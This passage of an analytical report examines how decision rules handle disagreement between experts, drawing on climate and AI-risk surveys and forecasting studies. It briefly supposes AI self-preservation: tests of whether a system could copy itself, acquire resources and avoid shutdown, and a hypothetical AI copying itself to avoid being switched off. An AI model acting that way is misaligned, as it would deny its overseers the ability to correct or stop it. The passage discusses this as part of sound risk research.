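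### Incompetent experts or a hard question

Smithson's explanation for conflict aversion is that disagreement makes people doubt their sources. *Decision making under conflictive uncertainty*, a thesis from the Australian National University, provides the most direct evidence because it varied how credible the sources seemed and measured the effect on people's preferences. Preventing the loss of credibility weakened conflict aversion and sometimes removed it.

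The American insurers fit this explanation badly. For fire, 58% agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same precise figure, but only 20% did when the figures conflicted. The share who thought at least one firm had not done its work well rose from 15% to 44%. For floods and hurricanes, these opinions did not change significantly. Yet fire was the hazard for which insurers charged less under conflict than under imprecision, so doubts about competence do not by themselves make people more cautious. An insurer with good records of house fires may have decided that the firm with the higher figure was wrong.

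Insurers seem to have read disagreement about hurricanes differently. Even when both firms estimated 1%, 83% of the insurers called the chance of hurricane damage highly difficult to estimate, compared with 38% for fire and 8% for floods. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect experts to converge only where there are enough data. On this view, conflict where data are lacking is a sign that the question is unsettled, and insurers may find a precise consensus more suspicious than a dispute.

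How people explain disagreement between experts also varies with their knowledge and numeracy. Benjamin and Budescu describe earlier research in which people who knew less about a topic, or were less comfortable with numbers, tended to blame incompetence. Better-informed people tended to blame bias and conflicts of interest, and more numerate people tended to blame chance. A minister and her chief scientist could therefore draw different conclusions about the forecasters from the same two forecasts.

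People may also be more pessimistic when experts disagree. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (2019) suggests that they may feel they have to choose one of the two estimates, and that the more conservative one is the prudent choice. When experts agree on a range, people don't face this pressure because they can settle on the middle without contradicting anybody.

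Most of the experiments cannot separate these explanations from a simpler one, that people react differently to two isolated numbers than to a continuous range. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (2015) notes that its author knew of no study in which people were told that a probability was "either 0.2 or 0.5" without conflict between sources. If two experts both said "either 10% or 30%", they would agree but leave the same two possibilities as a dispute. A town that found this equally worrying would be reacting to the two numbers rather than to disagreement between the experts.

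### Rules that separate conflict from imprecision

A decision rule can treat conflict between experts differently from imprecision only if it tracks which expert gave which probabilities. The economists Gajdos and Vergnaud proposed such a rule in 2013. It starts from each expert's own set of probabilities and allows the decision maker to have different attitudes to imprecision within a set and conflict between sets.

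A simple version for two experts and one possible loss shows the idea. Suppose expert *m* gives a range with midpoint *c*ₘ that extends *r*ₘ on either side. The town first reduces each range to one number,

*q*ₘ = *c*ₘ + *θr*ₘ,

and then combines the two numbers:

*q* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 + *κ*|*q*₁ − *q*₂|/2.

Here *θ* is the town's aversion to imprecision and *κ* its aversion to conflict, each between 0 and 1. If both experts say 10 to 30%, *q* is 20% plus *θ* times 10 percentage points. If one says 10% and the other 30%, *q* is 20% plus *κ* times 10 percentage points. The town is therefore conflict averse, in Smithson's sense, when *κ* is greater than *θ*. If *θ* is 0.4 and *κ* is 0.7, *q* is 24% when the experts agree, so the town does nothing, and 27% when they conflict, so it pays 25 points for protection. If *θ* and *κ* are both 1, the formula becomes the worst-case rule.

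The second step amounts to averaging the experts with the least favourable weights the town is willing to consider. Athanassoglou and Bosetti used the same limit on weights for solar research, with *κ* equal to √2 times their *b* when there are two experts and alpha is 1. They left imprecise experts for future work, so their method has no counterpart to *θ*.

The Paris students' choices do not fit this formula with fixed values. They treated an agreed range of 0 to 20% like a known 19%, which implies a *θ* of 0.9. But they treated an agreed range of 80 to 100% like a known 86%, which implies a *θ* of −0.4, a liking for imprecision. Baillon and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weight on a loss depend freely on both the range and the kind of uncertainty. Their model describes the students better, but before using it for a new dispute, a ministry would have to measure its own attitude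 to the range in that dispute.

In their work on disagreement aversion, Antoine Bommier and co-authors study conflict between experts that the usual rules do not capture. Suppose one expert says a policy will certainly yield 50 points, while another says it is equally likely to yield 0 or 100. Both put its expected utility at 50. The worst-case rule, the alpha rule and the smooth ambiguity model all start from each expert's expected utility, so they score the policy at 50, as if the experts agreed completely.

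Bommier and co-authors propose combining the experts' probabilities cautiously before calculating any utility. In an extreme version, the ministry could use the lower of the two experts' probabilities of reaching each level. The policy would then have a 50% chance of yielding at least 50 points and no chance of yielding 100, for a score of 25. The ministry would therefore prefer a sure 40, although both experts rate the policy above 40. It would have to tell the experts that it was rejecting their shared recommendation because their reasons for it were incompatible.

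## Measuring and choosing the degree of ambiguity aversion

A ministry that uses the alpha rule needs a value for alpha, and one that uses the smooth ambiguity model needs to know how sharply *φ* should curve. The experts can't supply either number, because both describe how the ministry responds to the experts' disagreement. Economists have tried to infer such numbers from bets, investment choices and share prices.

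### Bets at the Paris climate conference

Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators, including three heads of delegation, and most of the others came from campaign groups or research. Each person bet on whether a ball would be red or black. The prize was €50, but only one respondent in 50 played for real money. They could draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, draw from a second urn, or say they didn't mind which.

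The second urn came in three versions. In one, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black. In another, two experts with excellent track records disagreed, one saying that all the balls were red and the other that all were black. The third, like Ellsberg's, held 100 balls in unknown proportions. Later, 189 university students made the same choices for €15.

| Second urn | Group | Preferred the known urn | Indifferent | Preferred the second urn |
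|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Policymakers | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| | Students | 17% | 71% | 12% |
| Two experts | Policymakers | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| | Students | 62% | 31% | 6% |
| Unknown proportions | Policymakers | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |
| | Students | 70% | 21% | 9% |

Someone who maximises expected utility and has no reason to favour either colour would be indifferent every time, but only 18% of the policymakers were. The urn with two experts is the closest to a ministry's problem. Of the 80 policymakers, 41 avoided it (51%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points) and only 16 preferred it. The true share who are averse to ambiguity may be higher, because respondents chose their own colour, which gave anyone who trusted one expert more a reason to pick that urn.

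The experiment shows how many people were averse to ambiguity but not how averse they were, because participants did not have to state how much they would pay to avoid it.

Berger and Bosetti argue that the policymakers' ambiguity aversion does not come from an inability to handle probabilities. Of the 46 policymakers who avoided the urn with unknown proportions, 22 correctly treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to the one with known proportions. People from outside the OECD and people who were worse with numbers were more likely to get the coin-toss urn wrong, but neither trait had a detectable effect on attitudes to ambiguity.

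The argument is weaker for the negotiators. Thirty of the 43 were not indifferent to the urn with unknown proportions, and 23 of those 30 were also not indifferent to the coin-toss urn, even though it gives exactly a 50% chance. Nobody explained this to them and then asked whether they wanted to change their choices, which is the test that matters in the dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is rational.

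### What negotiators did with climate forecasts

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues studied how 217 policymakers at the same conference, more than half of them negotiators, used scientific forecasts (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, 2017). The policymakers first gave their own probabilities that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or above 4°C. They then saw the range of forecasts from major climate models for a specific emissions path and gave their probabilities for that path.

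About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, and another 61% moved towards them. On average, their answers stayed closer to their original estimates than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 European business students moved further, and 25% of them adopted the forecasts almost exactly. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the policymakers may have been more confident in their own views or reluctant to depart from their country's negotiating position. The policymakers may also have allowed for the chance that emissions would not follow the path they were asked to assume.

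This was a test of beliefs, but it shows why an official's decisions are a poor guide to her attitude to ambiguity. Suppose two camps put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and 30%. An official's own estimate is 2%, and she gives it 60% of the weight and each camp's 20%. She then acts on a probability of 9.2%, which is below both camps' figures. An observer who assumed that she relied only on the two camps would conclude that she liked ambiguity, when in fact she had given most of the weight to her own lower estimate.

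Bosetti and colleagues also varied how they presented the forecasts. Policymakers' answers were closer to the forecasts when the graph showed each model as a separate dot as well as the overall range, except for warming above 4°C. Seeing the models disagree therefore doesn't seem to have made them trust the forecasts less. The format had no significant effect on the business students.

### One prior or several

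In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whether people choose as though they had a single prior. They reanalysed an experiment from 2014 in which 154 participants in California each made 50 investment choices, dividing a budget among three assets each time. One asset paid out with a known probability of one third. The other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds, and participants could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of both.

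Few people follow any rule perfectly, so Dembo and colleagues calculated how much each budget would have to shrink for a person's choices to fit the rule. A score of 0.9 means each budget had to shrink by 10%. The table shows how many participants scored above 0.9 under each kind of rule.

| Rule | Share scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with all three outcomes equally likely | 28.6% |
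| Alpha rule, with the best alpha for each person | 39.6% |
| Any sensible rule that treats the three outcomes as equally likely | 44.8% |
| Any sensible rule that allows several priors | 68.2% |

A rule is "sensible" here if it never prefers an option with a plainly worse distribution of payoffs. The last group fits best partly because it includes all the others. To check whether this was the only reason, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who treated the three outcomes as equally likely but made random errors. Allowing several priors improved the fit more for real participants than for simulated ones, so some of the real participants did respond to ambiguity.

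But no single rule described every participant. The alpha rule fitted 42.9% of them better than any rule with equally likely outcomes, and the reverse was true for 44.8%. Expected utility also fitted these choices about as well as it fitted those of 168 people in an otherwise identical experiment with known probabilities.

The best-fitting values of alpha were mostly just above ½, which is neutral in this experiment, so aversion was mild on average. However, these estimates assume that participants took every possible division of the two thirds seriously. As with the bets on Urn I, choices reveal only a combination of alpha and the width of the range. An alpha of 0.55 with the full range produces the same choices as 0.6 with a range half as wide, or 1 with a range a tenth as wide. In the ministry's example, strong abatement is best when alpha is above 0.625. A participant with a measured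 alpha of 0.55 would have a true alpha above 0.625 if she considered less than 40% of the full range.

### From a small bet to a climate model

Climate economists need a measure of how strong ambiguity aversion is. *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, an earlier working paper by Berger and Bosetti (2016), reports that relative ambiguity aversion is constant, as Millner and colleagues assumed in their climate calculations. The size of the coefficient *ξ* has come from other work. Gollier and Gierlinger assumed that people would give up about 10% of the value of a simple lottery to avoid its ambiguity, and found that this required a *ξ* of roughly 5 to 10.

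Suppose, for example, that the economy will grow by either 20% or nothing, and the decision-maker considers every probability of growth from 0 to 100% equally likely. With a risk aversion *η* of 2 and no ambiguity aversion, the decision-maker values this prospect the same as certain growth of 9.1%. A *ξ* of 5 lowers the figure to 8.4%, and a *ξ* of 10 lowers it to 7.7%. Average growth is 10%, so a 10% premium is one percentage point, which corresponds to a *ξ* of about 7.

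If the choice is instead between growth of 2% and nothing, the same 10% premium requires a *ξ* of about 60. The penalty for ambiguity rises with the square of the stakes, so a given percentage premium implies a much higher coefficient when the stakes are small. In a €50 bet, a person with a *ξ* of 10 and €50,000 of wealth would pay only about 6 cents to swap the urn with two disagreeing experts for the known one, whereas a 10% premium would be €2.50. People who pay that much are probably thinking about the bet in isolation from the rest of their wealth, which nobody can do with a global climate loss.

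Ju and Miao set the coefficient of ambiguity aversion at 8.864 because that value made their model reproduce the returns on financial assets. This avoids relying on small bets. But any part of the returns that the rest of the model doesn't explain ends up in the estimate of ambiguity aversion. The estimate also reflects the attitudes of investors, who are richer than most of the people climate change will harm.

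Ju and Miao's coefficient also uses a different scale. It applies to consumption, like Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni's *µ*, while *ξ* applies to utility. With *η* at 2, a value of 8.864 on the consumption scale corresponds to a *ξ* of about 6.9. The two estimates therefore agree fairly well, but entering 8.864 directly as *ξ* would overstate the aversion Ju and Miao found.

The meaning of a coefficient also depends on how the modeller measures utility. With the exponential *φ*, a *k* of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 100 represents the same attitude as a *k* of 5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a constant relative coefficient, the units don't matter but the zero point does. In the earlier example with a logarithmic *φ*, the camps' figures of 40 and 90 gave a certainty equivalent 5 points below their average. If the modeller adds 100 to every utility, which changes no choice under expected utility,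 the penalty falls to 1.9 points. The modeller could prevent this by adjusting *φ*, but that would change the coefficient. Dembo and colleagues left the smooth model out of their test largely because its results depend on the scale of utility.

Even with the right scale, people might treat ambiguity in a climate negotiation differently from ambiguity in a bet. Berger and Bosetti cite some studies in which laboratory measures predicted behaviour elsewhere, but call the evidence relatively scarce. They also note that policymakers may respond differently to uncertainty in a field where they feel competent.

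### Whose attitude should count

Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, object that people at a climate conference are far from representative of the public, which has an important role in policy in most democracies. They ran an experiment with 1,500 people in Spain, chosen to match the population by sex, age and education. Each participant joined a group of five and received €5, which a thief might steal. Participants could contribute to protecting the money, but this worked only if the group's total reached a threshold of either €5 or €10.

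Some participants knew the probabilities of theft and of each threshold. Others had only bounds on the probabilities of theft, no probabilities for the thresholds, or both. Ambiguity had no effect on average contributions, although a model based on the worst-case rule predicted that they would be highest when both theft and the threshold were ambiguous.

This doesn't prove that the Spanish public is neutral towards ambiguity. Participants also had to guess what the others would contribute, and the instructions never mentioned that any probabilities were missing. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suspect that many people have only a vague sense of a probability even when they are told the exact figure. Still, a ministry that claims to be cautious on the public's behalf can't cite this experiment as support. A survey also couldn't include the future generations who will live with much of the damage.

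The case for using officials' own attitudes is that officials make the decisions. Berger and Bosetti's results are useful for predicting what governments will agree to. Berger and Bosetti also argue that if ambiguity aversion isn't a mistake, models that include it are better suited to guiding policy. At most, their argument would show that a cautious policy is reasonable, not that a government should be exactly as cautious as its negotiators are when they bet on coloured balls.

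The remaining option is to choose the coefficient on ethical grounds and defend it openly, as governments do with some discount rates. Officials may then pick whatever value supports the policy they already want. They could reduce this risk by fixing the value before they see the results, or by applying the same value to many decisions.

Of these answers, the evidence best supports treating the degree of aversion as an open ethical choice. The public has the strongest claim in principle, but its attitude to losses on this scale is unknown. The experiments suggest that mild aversion is common and that people differ widely. These findings make some caution defensible, but they don't justify any particular degree of aversion.

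### Publishing the values at which the choice changes

A ministry may not need to choose a single value of alpha. It could publish the values at which its preferred policy changes and let ministers or voters judge whether their own alpha is above or below each one. For its three abatement policies, these values were 0.28 and 0.625.

Few people have an opinion about whether alpha is above 0.625, but the ministry can restate the question in terms of points gained and lost. Under the alpha rule, a point in the worst case is worth *α*/(1 − *α*) points in the best case, which is 1.67 when alpha is 0.625. Compared with moderate abatement, strong abatement loses 20 points if camp A is right and gains 12 if camp C is right, and the ratio of that loss to that gain is also 1.67. Ministers can therefore debate whether the possible gain is worth the possible loss without knowing anyone's alpha.

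The same approach works for the smooth model. The ministry switched from moderate to strong abatement at a *k* of about 0.028. At that value, a policy that one camp rates at 0 and an equally credible camp rates at 100 is worth the same as a sure 23. Someone neutral towards ambiguity would value it at 50, and someone with a 10% premium would value it at 45. The ministry would therefore prefer strong abatement to moderate only if it were far more averse to ambiguity than the 10% premium implies. But to choose between strong abatement and doing nothing, it only needs to know that people are averse to ambiguity at all.

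Sometimes the published values would show that attitudes to ambiguity hardly affect the decision. In Athanassoglou and Bosetti's study of solar research, people with very different values of alpha could have agreed to double the budget.

The published values depend on which camps the ministry includes. Once it added camp D, which expected abatement to ruin the economy, no value of alpha favoured strong abatement. The ministry would have to publish the values for each plausible list of camps, so that readers could see whether the decision depended on their attitude to ambiguity or on which camps it had consulted.

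## Surveys of AI experts: how rival views of AI risk differ from climate models

To apply these rules to artificial intelligence (AI), a ministry needs a list of camps and the probabilities each camp assigns to good and bad outcomes under each policy. But AI experts have mostly published a single number, the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity, often called p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites figures ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%.

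Surveys give a less extreme picture, but their results depend on who answers and what they are asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question from an audience at Harvard. Part of the difference is probably due to the kind of person who attends such an event.

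Open questions give a different impression. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers described their worries in their own words, and only about 3% were most worried about existential risk. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey results can be consistent with each other, since a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. But a ministry cannot determine from these surveys how much weight each view deserves.

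### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to find out why the camps disagree. In April and May 2023 their organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The other two sceptics and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued with one another online and in video calls.

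| Median answer | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

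The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's figure fell. Persuasion explains only part of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

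The participants also looked for developments before 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would on average reduce the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. A government that waited until 2030 for this answer could therefore expect to face nearly the same disagreement.

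The groups disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it eventually would. Suppose the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over 1,000 years and the concerned group spread their 40% evenly over the years to 2100. If a government discounts future losses at 1.5% a year, the concerned group's expected loss is about 12 times the sceptics'. At 0.1% a year, it is only about twice as large. How much the dispute matters to the government therefore depends partly on its discount rate.

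Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how common either view is. But it shows that two well-informed groups can still assign very different probabilities after long discussion, which is the situation the ambiguity rules are meant for.

### Two camps or a continuous range

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for camps in a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 AI experts and graduate students responded, about two thirds of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field describes two clusters of beliefs: that AI is a controllable tool whose catastrophic risks people overstate, and that advanced AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own.

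The evidence for two separate camps is weaker than the labels suggest. Field found that certain beliefs tend to go together, but the same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes. The average answers to the main "tool" statements were close to the middle of the scale. A ministry that split these experts into two camps might give all the weight to positions few of them hold. Apart from rounding, the averages for AI safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they seem to come from only seven people.

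Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

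The answers in Field's survey are levels of agreement, so they describe the camps but give the ministry no probabilities to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed 111 national security experts, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of them put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. These answers don't provide probabilities either, because someone who expects a 2% risk and tolerates 1% gives the same answer as someone who expects 30% and tolerates 20%.

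### A panel that considered two policies

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a table of priors. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each AI risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".

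| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | about 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | about 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment (systems pursuing unintended goals) | about 17% | 9% |

The experts behind these averages disagreed most about the tails. They typically expected "substantial" harm but differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. The climate-sensitivity curves show the same pattern. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with precedents. Those three risks have no historical record to base estimates on.

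The panelists were specialists in AI risk, and some had put themselves forward, so they may have been more worried than AI experts in general. The ministry also can't combine their figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With exactly a 10% chance for each of the 18, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, or 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

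### No shared theory and no shared variable

Rival climate models start from the same basic physics, such as the conservation of energy, and disagree about processes such as cloud formation. People with rival views of AI risk have no comparable shared theory. For example, many safety researchers accept instrumental convergence, the idea that capable systems will tend to seek survival and resources whatever their final goals. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics generally distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

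*Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI on a podcast, finds that the camps disagree about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Data might settle the factual disagreements but not the moral ones.

Climate models share errors as well as physics. AI camps have no common theory, which might make them more independent of each other, but the estimates within a camp seem unlikely to be independent. For both of Rosenberg and colleagues' groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that the eleven members of a group learn from each other and so do not provide eleven independent estimates.

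Climate researchers also publish full probability distributions for the same quantity, such as climate sensitivity, whereas AI experts usually give one probability for an event that can differ from survey to survey.

| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than 1 million people or world output below $1 trillion a year | Starting before 2100 |
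| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given |
| Saeri and colleagues | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | By late 2030 |

A future in which people live comfortably but have permanently lost control to AI would count in the 2023 survey but not in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion would count only in the Delphi study. The concerned group's 20% and the Delphi panel's 22% for dangerous capabilities are close, but the first is for a much larger loss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). The ministry can't combine these figures in one set of priors, because its rules compare camps' probabilities for the same outcomes.

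The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave full distributions on a common scale, but each level of the scale covered ten kinds of harm. One expert might have been thinking of deaths and another of the collapse of democracy when they chose "catastrophic".

### Why a headline probability is not a prior

Climate modellers can run a model with high emissions and again with low emissions. A government needs to know the difference between the two results. A headline p(doom), by contrast, is usually an average over the policies the expert thinks governments might adopt. In the invented example below, three experts consider whether governments will impose strict controls on AI.

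| Expert | Chance of strict controls | Catastrophe with controls | Catastrophe without | Headline p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Second | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 80% | 1% | 21% | 5% |

The first two experts have the same p(doom), but the first thinks controls would reduce the risk by 30 percentage points and the second thinks they would have no effect. The third has the lowest p(doom), 5%, mostly because she assumes governments will impose controls, which she expects to reduce the risk by 20 points. A ministry would therefore be wrong to treat her 5% as a reason to do nothing.

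Experts' risk estimates reflect the policies they expect. The three concerned participants who became more hopeful because policymakers were paying attention would presumably have become more worried again if that attention had faded. The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, so their headline figures combine forecasts about technology and politics.

*The Economics of p(doom)* splits p(doom) into four component probabilities, which could help if a policy affected only one of them. But it presents these numbers as rough guesses chosen to fit experts' published totals, and many other combinations would fit equally well.

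Saeri and colleagues' two scenarios come closer to a comparison of policies. The researchers described pragmatic mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments, because they feared that more detail would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One could have pictured voluntary testing by companies and another a licensing law, as if climate modellers had each used a different emissions path under the label "moderate abatement". The fall from 22% to 12% therefore can't be attributed to any particular policy a ministry could adopt.

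### Testing the camps against events

Researchers can check climate models against a century of temperature records, although those records are of limited help with extreme warming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Their forecasts also change quickly. In 2022 the median researcher expected an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060, but a year later that date had moved to 2047.

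New events can change the ministry's weights only if the camps gave those events different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, each camp's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what happened. If two equally weighted camps gave an event probabilities of 30% and 10%, and it occurs, their weights become 75% and 25%. In a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. The accuracy of their near-term forecasts would therefore give little evidence about which group to trust on extinction.

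Camps may also interpret the same event differently. Suppose an AI system copies itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. Someone who sees AI as a tool might blame poor instructions and expect engineers to fix the fault, while someone who sees it as an agent might take it as a first sign of the drive they had predicted. The dispute need not be permanent, because the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would raise their risk estimates, and the concerned group said that years without such demonstrations would lower theirs.

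Some of the camps' claims now come with dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The outcome will be a good test of forecasts of AI's mathematical ability, but it may not show who is right about catastrophe.

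The Delphi panel's forecasts are more relevant and can be checked sooner. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual, and the other six at least a 5% chance. Added together, these probabilities mean that at least two of the 24 risks would be expected to cause a catastrophe. If none does, that will be evidence against the forecasts, but only weak evidence if the risks tend to occur together. Researchers would also have to agree on whether AI had caused a given loss and whether governments had continued with business as usual.

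### Harms that nobody has listed

All the decision rules add up utilities over a list of possible outcomes. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list them all. They contrast this with climate science, where researchers can assign probabilities to defined quantities such as temperature, sea level and extinction rates. They divide harmful events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined.

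They illustrate the difficulty with a standard insurance model in which the total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*).

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of harmful events up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of events times the average loss. Suppose past AI accidents have occurred twice a year and cost $1 billion each. An analyst who relies on history expects losses of $2 billion a year. If someone then thinks of a new kind of attack that has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $500 billion, the expected loss rises to $7 billion a year, although nothing in the world has changed.

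Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team regularly write detailed scenarios of catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta, given the bomb's exact location, the amount of explosive and the wind. Such detail can lower an estimate as well as raise it, because a vaguely imagined disaster may seem less likely once someone has to explain each step.

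The process can identify harms that nobody had imagined, but it can't show how many remain. This limits how well the worst-case rule can protect a ministry against surprises, because the rule covers only outcomes that at least one camp has described. Of the methods described earlier, only Dominitz and Manski's residual possibility allows for outcomes that no camp has described.

### Where climate economics has the same problems

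The comparison so far makes climate economics look better grounded than it is, because physics covers only part of the calculation. The evidence behind the damage functions for severe warming is almost as thin as the evidence about AI. The EPA's damage modules also don't fully account for catastrophes, so missing harms are a problem in climate economics as well as in AI.

The interviews about the Atlantic circulation showed that experts can be as divided on climate tipping points as on AI. But each scientist gave separate answers for 2, 4 and 6°C of warming, so Berger and colleagues could work out how much each thought the risk would fall if governments limited warming.

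AI researchers could collect the same kind of answers without first agreeing on a theory. They could ask each expert how likely AI is to cause more than a million deaths by 2035 if companies may release any system, and again if an outside body must first approve the most capable ones. The camps might disagree as much as before, but the ministry would learn how much each camp expects the approval rule to reduce the risk.

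## Applying the decision rules to AI policy

Suppose the ministry has asked AI experts how probable each outcome is under three policies and combined their answers with its own utilities. Under light rules, companies publish their own safety tests. Under targeted rules, an outside body must approve the most capable systems. Under strict rules, every large system needs a licence, and the state grants few.

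In this invented example, the experts fall into three camps. The control camp fears that people will lose control over AI. The ordinary-harms camp expects little worse than fraud, accidents and lost jobs. The power camp fears that strict rules would concentrate power in a few hands or let a hostile country build advanced AI first.

| Policy | Control camp | Ordinary-harms camp | Power camp | Average with equal weights | Lowest figure |
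|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 20 | 80 | 70 | 56.7 | 20 |
| Targeted rules | 45 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Strict rules | 60 | 50 | 25 | 45 | 25 |

The ministry chooses targeted rules under the worst-case rule, with equal weights, and under the alpha rule if alpha is above one sixth. No value of alpha leads it to choose strict rules. But the agreement between these decision rules depends on which camps the ministry consulted.

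| Camps consulted | Choice under the worst-case rule | Choice with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Targeted | Targeted |
| All but the control camp | Light | Light |
| All but the ordinary-harms camp | Targeted | Targeted |
| All but the power camp | Strict | Targeted |

Under the worst-case rule, an official can get strict regulation by persuading colleagues that the power camp isn't serious, or light regulation by persuading them that the control camp isn't.

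Adding the power camp moves the ministry from strict rules to targeted ones, much as adding camp D weakened its climate policy. This happens even though a larger set of priors usually counts as greater ambiguity aversion. *Playing it Safe* (2023), a theoretical paper on which actions appeal to cautious people, makes the general point that the larger set may include beliefs under which the safe action looks especially bad.

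### Why aversion need not mean stricter rules

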